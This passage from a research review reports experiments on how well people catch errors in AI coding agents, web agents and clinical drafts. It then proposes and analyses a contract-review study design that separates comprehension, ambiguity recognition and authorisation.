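Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish three things that "oversight" can mean and measure each one separately.

| Kind of oversight | What it covers | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Reading code, rereading the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
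| Effective | Whether the checking worked | Whether the person found and fixed a seeded error |

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. For two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. For the remaining two, it failed the checks and had a comment describing the problem.

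Participants had to get each function to pass the checks before handing it over. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more.

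One silent-defect task had no usable outcome. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of the remaining 71 (39%) and handed over faulty code in the other 43.

### Checking without finding the defect

In a task called Billing, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both cancelled charges and refunds. Three tests with invented amounts show how a participant could work on this code without learning about the defect.

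| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| An approved charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 15 | 40 | 40 |
| An approved charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The test with the cancelled charge is sensible because it covers a real requirement, but correct and faulty code give the same result on it. Only the test with a refund distinguishes them. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help either, because the request doesn't specify what could be wrong.

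Dissanayake and colleagues traced participants' messages, tests and edits to see how far they got in each task, and found that the 43 unresolved tasks ended at different points.

| How far the participant got | Unresolved tasks |
|---|---|
| Obtained the required pass and checked nothing else | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
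| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but most failures happened because they did not think of a test that could expose the defect. When they did produce such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. This suggests that a tool might help more by listing untested requirements than by reminding people to check, although the researchers did not try either.

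Whether a check is generic or relevant is partly a matter of judgment. One researcher classified all the messages and tests. A second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first in 75% of cases.

The overall success rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose for the six tasks. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a function that was meant to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's code also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11.

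### After a mistake comes to light

Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made additional checks about as often in both rounds, in about 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second. But they recognised the defect in 54% of second-round tasks, up from 31%, a significant rise after accounting for differences between tasks. Their tests also seemed better targeted, though that change could be due to chance.

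Participants may have learned what to look for from the results they saw between rounds, and they had also had more practice. One participant was surprised to fail a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. People who approve an agent's work in their jobs rarely get a list of their mistakes after three decisions, so they may not improve in the same way.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one task with correct code separated the failure from the defect, they resolved only 1 of 11.

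This is weak evidence that the effect fades. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference was still significant after adjusting for difficulty. The published counts are also inconsistent, because the overall success rate after a visible failure (40%) implies 14 resolved defects, but the two sequences add up to 13. In groups this small, one more success could change whether the result is significant (p = .046). If the effect does fade this quickly, the known errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting would have to appear often to keep reviewers alert.

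### Confidence, thoroughness and time

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants handed over code with the defect unresolved, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Having a colleague recheck every solution rated 3 or below would have caught nine of the 43 faulty ones.

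Laboratory incentives explain part of the poor checking but not participants' confidence. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem worth the effort. When a mistake does little harm, the authorisation threshold is low and a quick look may be enough. But participants who knew they had only taken a quick look should have reported being unsure, and few did.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when participants had resolved the defect and 3.49 when they had not. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, in the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A rating of 3 may therefore be a warning from someone who normally gives 5, but not from someone who always gives 3. Participants also gave these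 ratings after the task, when those who had just found and repaired a defect had good reason to think they had been thorough. Ratings collected before they knew of any defect might be less informative.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They must have spent part of the extra time on the repair. In the tasks they resolved, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would succeed.

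A larger experiment separates the time people spend on checking from the time they spend on repairs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to each say whether ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. When an assertion was wrong, participants who spotted the mistake took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97. When the assertion was correct, right and wrong judgments took about equally long. Spotting a mistake therefore took longer than missing it even when nobody had to repair anything, though the difference was much smaller than in the coding tasks.

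The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their average confidence was close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. This is stronger evidence than the 36-person study provides that confidence does not reveal missed errors, because it comes from more people and covers 26 functions. However, the researchers set out to study explanatory comments, and examined the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only after noticing it in the data.

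One function returned the elements that two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion about it failed only when the first list contained duplicates, much as the billing defect appeared only with a refund. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They usually looked for a counterexample only after they had begun to suspect an assertion, so they often did not test plausible assertions that were wrong.

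The two studies disagree about whether expertise helps. In the coding tasks, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or use of AI tools predicted accuracy. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in the coding tasks either, so people who often delegate to agents should not assume that practice has made them good at reviewing the results.

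### Reviewing a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use an agent to find information or shop online. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and keeps a trace, a record of its plan and actions with screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents. The researchers used mistakes the agent had made itself, so the results do not depend on how realistic planted mistakes are.

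In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another participant believed a log that listed three items added to an online food order, although the basket contained only two.

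Some of the disagreement was about what counted as a correct answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend prices. In a different task, one of these three saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. A researcher who scored every departure from the answer key as a missed error would have misread these decisions.

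Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three shorter displays in the second study. The flowchart display showed the agent's steps as a diagram. The citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. For each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. They could also say there was not enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

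| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

Participants liked the specification best and also found the most errors with it, so choosing by preference would have led to the right design in this case. But it ranked barely ahead of the citation display, and each display had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study and had practice with the agent.

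Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process most prominent, which may be why participants missed the most errors with it. A reasonable plan is poor evidence of a correct answer, because the agent can plan to look up a child's ticket price and then guess it. But participants felt lost when a display showed little of the process, and they went back to the full trace more often when using the specification.

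### A faster display and more confident mistakes

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table give counts derived from the published averages.

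| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. The whole increase came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers, and they caught the same number of errors as before.

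They did so faster, but the evidence for the time saving is weak. The estimated difference in time was −0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no saving.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that lower confidence could have prompted a second look. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. The effect is uncertain too, since it rests on 11 missed errors per interface and the lower end of its confidence interval is just above zero (0.01). Similarly, Kaufman and Murali found that programmers were more confident, but not more accurate, with comments that left out part of what an assertion required than with no comment.

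Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had marked the requirements by hand according to the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick beside it. The participant then saw the agent's mistake repeated in what looked like a check of the trace. Ticks from an independent source might not have this effect.

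Participants could also use the web freely, and many worked out the answer themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so people may miss more errors at work than they did in the study.

### Doctors who sign off AI drafts

Doctors also miss errors in AI drafts, despite having more expertise and more reason to be careful than most participants in these experiments. Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors. Some physicians therefore seem to have edited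 a draft but left the error in it, just as programmers ran tests that could not reveal the defect. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer.

Even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. The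 review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

Human review can work well in other conditions. A review of speech technology in clinical notes, *For the record*, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. The mistake was real rather than planted, but it was the only invented statement in 50 drafts.

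Review may work better for transcripts because the person correcting one can often compare it with what they remember of the consultation. Memory helps less with omissions, which *For the record* describes as particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. An approver who sees only an agent's finished work must first find evidence to compare it with.

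Approvers can sometimes get the evidence earlier. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides reviewing finished work, they set limits for the agent in advance, planned the task with it and watched it run. A developer who has agreed with the agent how refunds should work may be more likely to test a refund afterwards. The interviews do not show whether this happens. An experiment could test it by having all participants review the same faulty code, with only half planning the task with the agent first.

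## How can one study measure all three?

One study can measure comprehension, ambiguity recognition and authorisation if every participant works through a set of files like the contract file. The set needs sound outputs, outputs with a factual error, and outputs that leave a material question unresolved. Both kinds of flawed output are needed because someone who checks every figure may catch all the factual errors and still overlook a missing page.

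### The cases and the answer key

Suppose a researcher writes 16 contract files and prepares three versions of each. In every version, the signed contract sets a 60-day notice period, and the tool drafts a termination letter based on the period it reports.

| Version | What the tool reports | Does the file settle the period? | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 days | Yes | Send the letter |
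| Factual error | 30 days | Yes | Hold the letter back and correct it |
| Open matter | 60 days, with no mention of an unsigned amendment | No | Ask for the signature page |

Each participant sees all 16 contracts once, eight in the sound version, four with the error and four with the open matter. Different participants see different versions of the same contract, so an unusually difficult contract affects all three versions about equally. Half the letters are unsound, meaning the file does not justify sending them.

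Before anyone takes part, at least two contract lawyers, working separately, should write an answer key based only on the file. It should include any unusual responses that deserve credit.

The researcher then assigns participants at random to one of two interfaces for the same tool. Interface A shows the report and the letter. Interface B also shows the clause behind each figure and lists incomplete documents. If participants chose their own interface, careful people might prefer B, and the results of their care would look like an effect of the design.

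### The order of the questions

Participants first decide what to do with each letter (send it, ask for a named document or refuse) and give a short reason. If the researcher began by asking whether the file settles the notice period, participants would look for a gap they might never have noticed at work. Asking after each decision would cause the same problem from the second file on, because participants would expect the question. The questions about facts and open matters should therefore wait until participants have made all 16 decisions and can no longer change them.

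The drawback is that people who reopen a file may now notice something they missed when they approved the letter. Their written reasons help, since someone who wrote "nobody signed the amendment" had seen the problem. The researcher can also ask about the 16th file immediately, because the questions can't influence any later decisions.

Participants need to know the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a simulated medical task in which the type of AI error did not detectably affect participants' behaviour. One explanation it offers is that non-experts may have given false alarms and missed cases equal weight, whereas doctors would not. It suggests that future studies could give the two errors different consequences.

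Participants give their ratings last, as they did in the survey that Villavicencio and colleagues placed after the medical questions. In that survey, participants rated whether they felt they understood when the system's answers might be wrong, and a researcher can compare this rating with their actual decisions. Participants may have noticed their own mistakes while answering the diagnostic questions, so their ratings may be lower than in ordinary use.

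### An invented result

Suppose the study produces these averages.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (1–7) | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 88% | 86% |
| Open matters flagged | 35% | 70% |
| Settled matters flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Sound steps authorised | 92% | 85% |
| Unsound steps authorised | 60% | 28% |

A team that measured only liking and comprehension would choose A. But A's users missed almost two-thirds of the open matters and authorised most of the unsound steps. B's users raised more false alarms and held back more sound letters, so greater caution explains part of the difference. They also told the cases apart better, with a d′ of 1.37 for flagging open matters and 1.62 for authorisation, compared with 0.90 and 1.15 for A's users.

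Because the same people answered all the questions, the researcher can also examine why they sent letters that depended on an open matter. If most of them had not noticed that the matter was open, the interface should make this more visible. If they had noticed and sent the letter anyway, as user C did, they may need clearer information about the consequences of a mistake.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly separates judgment from action. Participants estimate how likely it is that an AI partner chose correctly, and separately say whether they would accept the choice, undo it, ask for an explanation or check, or give a more specific instruction. The study scores how well the estimates and the actions each distinguish right choices from wrong ones.

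### How the error rate changes the better choice

Whether B's extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong at work. Let q be the share of steps that are unsound. As in the contract example, authorising a sound step gains 100, authorising an unsound one loses 900, and holding back counts as zero. The average result per step is:

A: 92 × (1 − q) − 540 × q

B: 85 × (1 − q) − 252 × q

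The 540 is 60% of 900, and the 252 is 28%. If q is the share of steps that are unsound, B is better when 288q is greater than 7(1 − q). This happens when q is above about 2.4%, and A is better when q is below that.

| Share of steps unsound | Interface A | Interface B | Authorise everything | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 82 | 90 | 0 |
| 3% | 73 | 75 | 70 | 0 |
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
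| 20% | −34 | 18 | −100 | 0 |
| 50% | −224 | −84 | −400 | 0 |

When half the steps are unsound, as in the test, both interfaces do worse than refusing everything. That is a poor reason to abandon B, because B does better than refusing everything when fewer than about 25% of steps are unsound. The table also weakens the case for A, which is the best option only when between about 2.2% and 2.4% of steps are unsound. Below that range, authorising everything without review is better than using either interface.

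A test set with many unsound outputs is useful for measuring how people respond to sound and unsound outputs, because participants see enough of each. But the overall result applies only to that mix. Before choosing an interface, an organisation has to estimate the error rate of the AI outputs it uses and recalculate the result for that rate.

The 2.4% threshold also depends on the payoffs. If people who held back always asked for evidence, and this settled the matter at a penalty of 20, a false alarm would no longer lose the whole benefit of a sound letter. The threshold above which B is better would then fall to about 0.5%. But a letter that depends on an open matter may turn out to be valid. If every unsound letter had only a one-in-five chance of being invalid, sending one would lose 100 on average instead of 900, and the threshold would rise to about 18%.

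### An experiment on approval and comprehension

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured approval and comprehension in the same experiment. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file built from raw invoice rows. The recipient and the file name look harmless, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to spot the violation.

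The researchers randomly varied nothing about the payoffs but compared four interfaces, with 20 people using each.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
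| The user's restriction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

With the payoffs from the contract example, the last interface would be better than the first if more than about 2.1% of actions were unsafe. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts were organised. After adjustment, the share of unsafe actions that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last interface, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

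This experiment comes close to the joint design, but it included no cases that the evidence leaves open, and its statements about consequences were all correct. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should include wrong or incomplete statements to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Rare errors

People may behave differently when errors are rare, so a researcher can't assume that rates measured in a test where half the AI's outputs are unsound will hold at work. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed T, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across groups.

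Sometimes the box marked the wrong shape in an image that contained no T. Participants could see the mistake just by looking inside the box, and they almost always caught it when the AI was often wrong. They caught significantly fewer of these mistakes when the AI was 95% accurate, although they received no feedback on their answers. Each person in that group saw only two such mistakes, and a later experiment with accuracies from 70% to 90% found a similar but non-significant trend. The evidence is therefore modest, but even a modest effect could change the choice between A and B. If B's users authorised 50% of unsound steps when errors were rare, and A's still authorised 60%, B would be better only above about 7%.

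A fully realistic test would require each participant to review many letters. If 2% of letters are unsound, a participant would see one in every 50, on average. A researcher can instead give a separate group a set with two unsound letters in 16 and check whether its authorisation rates differ from the main group's. The separate group needs four times as many people as the main group to produce the same number of decisions on unsound letters.

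False alarms also matter more when open matters are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files contain an open matter. A's users would correctly flag seven of those files and wrongly flag 98 settled ones, while B's users would correctly flag 14 and wrongly flag 196. With either interface, one flag in 15 would be genuine, compared with more than half in the test set. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting the share of alerts that are genuine and the manual work they create, because summary scores can look good when the event is rare.

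### Repeated decisions and sample size

Sixteen decisions by one person provide less information than 16 decisions by different people, because a cautious person tends to be cautious about every letter. A common approximation is:

effective number of decisions = total decisions / (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. If r is 0.2, six decisions per person give only as much information as three independent ones.

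Suppose the true rates of unsafe approval with Hossain and colleagues' last two interfaces match their raw results, 32.5% and 24.2%. A study would need about 455 independent decisions on unsafe actions per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person made six such decisions, with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, it would need about 150 people per interface, compared with the 20 that Hossain and colleagues had. Doubling the number of unsafe actions per person would reduce this only to about 120.

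The contracts are a sample, just as the participants are. If one badly scanned contract accounts for most of the missed errors, adding participants will give a more precise estimate of that contract's effect but won't show how people handle other contracts. The analysis should allow for differences between files as well as between people, as Hossain and colleagues' analysis does.

### Experts who disagree

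Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether the contract file is open. One may say the missing signatures leave the notice period uncertain, and the other that an amendment has no effect until somebody produces a signed copy. A researcher who settles this by majority vote will mark some participants wrong for holding a view that an expert shares.

The lawyers should therefore give their reasons. If one of them overlooked a page, discussion will resolve the disagreement. If they disagree about the law, the researcher can rewrite the file or score it separately. Dropping every disputed file would leave only clear cases and make the test easier than the actual work.

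Researchers should also measure how well raters agree before the raters discuss their judgements. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of online surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026) had two raters judge written answers and measured the raters' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.72 on whether AI had written an answer but only 0.47 on how detailed the answer was, although detail seems the more objective question.

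### Learning during the study

If participants find out during the study which letters were unsound, their later decisions will partly reflect what they have learned. This may have happened in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A study of ordinary approval should withhold this information until the end, unless users also receive it at work.

Even a few visible mistakes can change how much people rely on a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers hid the results of the further diagrams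 until the end so that participants could not learn from them.

Withholding results does not prevent all learning, because people also pick up patterns from the AI's answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing AI advice. After registering their plan, the researchers noticed that advice on earlier cases could influence the answers people gave before seeing advice on later ones, so they added each case's position in the sequence to their analysis. In the contract study, the researcher can randomise the order of the files and compare early decisions with late ones.

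### Participants who use AI to answer

Online participants may give the files and questions to a chatbot, in which case the study partly measures the chatbot. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

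Among the 199 people who were able to paste, suspected AI users answered a reading comprehension check correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. Three current chatbots all answered the question correctly when the researchers tried it, so the gap does not show that AI gave them wrong answers. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

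The comparison also largely reflects where people were recruited. In the standard survey, 83.7% of participants from the recruitment platform Mechanical Turk were suspected of using AI, compared with 8% of those from Prolific. By these figures, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where other problems with data quality are common. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI use, but they are a good reason to check for it.

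Simple countermeasures have limits. When the researchers asked one Prolific group not to use AI, nobody in it was flagged, but only 8% of the standard group were flagged, so the difference could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question. Excluding people who finished too quickly would not have worked, because suspected AI users took no less time than others.

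Supervised sessions would give the researcher more control over the contract study. In an online study, the researcher can ask people not to use other AI tools, record pasting with their consent, and decide beforehand whom to exclude. But if employees would normally consult a second chatbot about a contract, banning it makes the test less realistic, and the researcher may prefer to provide one and record its use.

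### The precedent of drug labels

US regulators have long treated understanding a label and making decisions based on it as separate things to test for non-prescription medicines. Federal regulations require that ordinary people, including those with low comprehension, be likely to read and understand these labels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require companies to test this, but its advice on how to do so is not binding.

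The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) covers tests of whether people understand a label and can apply it to a hypothetical case. Its *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) covers tests of whether people can correctly decide if a medicine suits them, given their own health. The agency prefers to see this decision tested in a separate study or while people use the product, though it allows a combined study. It also warns that comprehension results do not predict behaviour.

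People can understand a drug label without applying it correctly to themselves. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, describe studies of lovastatin, a cholesterol medicine. More than 90% of people understood basic facts such as the dose and the condition it treats. In a study of actual use, 209 people believed they could start taking it immediately, but only three of them met all the label's criteria, which included age, cholesterol level and medical history. Someone can understand a cholesterol limit without knowing their own level. Catlin and Brass add that small departures from a label are often harmless, so the other 206 were not all in danger.

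The FDA orders its questions much as the contract study does. The first question is whether it is okay for the participant to use the medicine, followed by "Why do you say that?" Questions about medical history come later because they could direct attention to particular warnings. A company that wants to ask whether people would buy the product asks at the end, and the FDA does not accept the answer in place of the decision about suitability. Cost or a relative's needs may influence a purchase, much as an attractive design may influence a satisfaction rating.

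The FDA guidance also advises against multiple-choice questions when the correct answer is "talk to a doctor", because people who don't know what to do may choose it as the answer that seems responsible. Participants in the contract study may guess "ask for more evidence" in the same way, which is another reason to make them name the document they want and to attach a penalty to asking.

Companies also set a target in advance. A study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target, so a good result from a small sample may not be enough. For example, an organisation might want reviewers to hold back at least 80% of unsound letters, with each participant judging one. If 85 of 100 participants hold theirs back, the interval starts at about 77% and the study fails, whereas the same rate among 400 participants puts the start at about 81% and the study succeeds.

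Drug labels are a limited precedent because regulators review their content, whereas an AI output may be wrong. The rules show how to separate and order the questions, but not how to test whether people catch errors in what they read.

### What to report

The FDA asks for the recruitment method, the reasons people dropped out, results for important subgroups, and participants' own words alongside the numbers. A study of AI outputs should also report:

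- the number of sound, wrong and open outputs, and how many of each kind participants authorised, questioned or refused. An average of 28% for unsound steps could combine 10% for factual errors with 46% for open matters.
- the shares of open and settled matters that participants flagged, and their comprehension scores, with any baseline for guessing.
- the share of unsound outputs in the test, the share expected at work, and the error rate at which the preferred interface changes.
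- the gains and losses used in the calculation, and what participants knew about them.
- who wrote the answer key and when, how far the experts agreed, and which files the researcher changed or dropped.
- the order of the questions and any feedback participants received.
- intervals that allow for repeated decisions and differences between files.
- the rules for excluding participants, with results before and after excluding suspected AI users.
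- satisfaction and trust ratings on their own. If a researcher averages them into an overall score, a popular interface can make up for unsound steps with good ratings.
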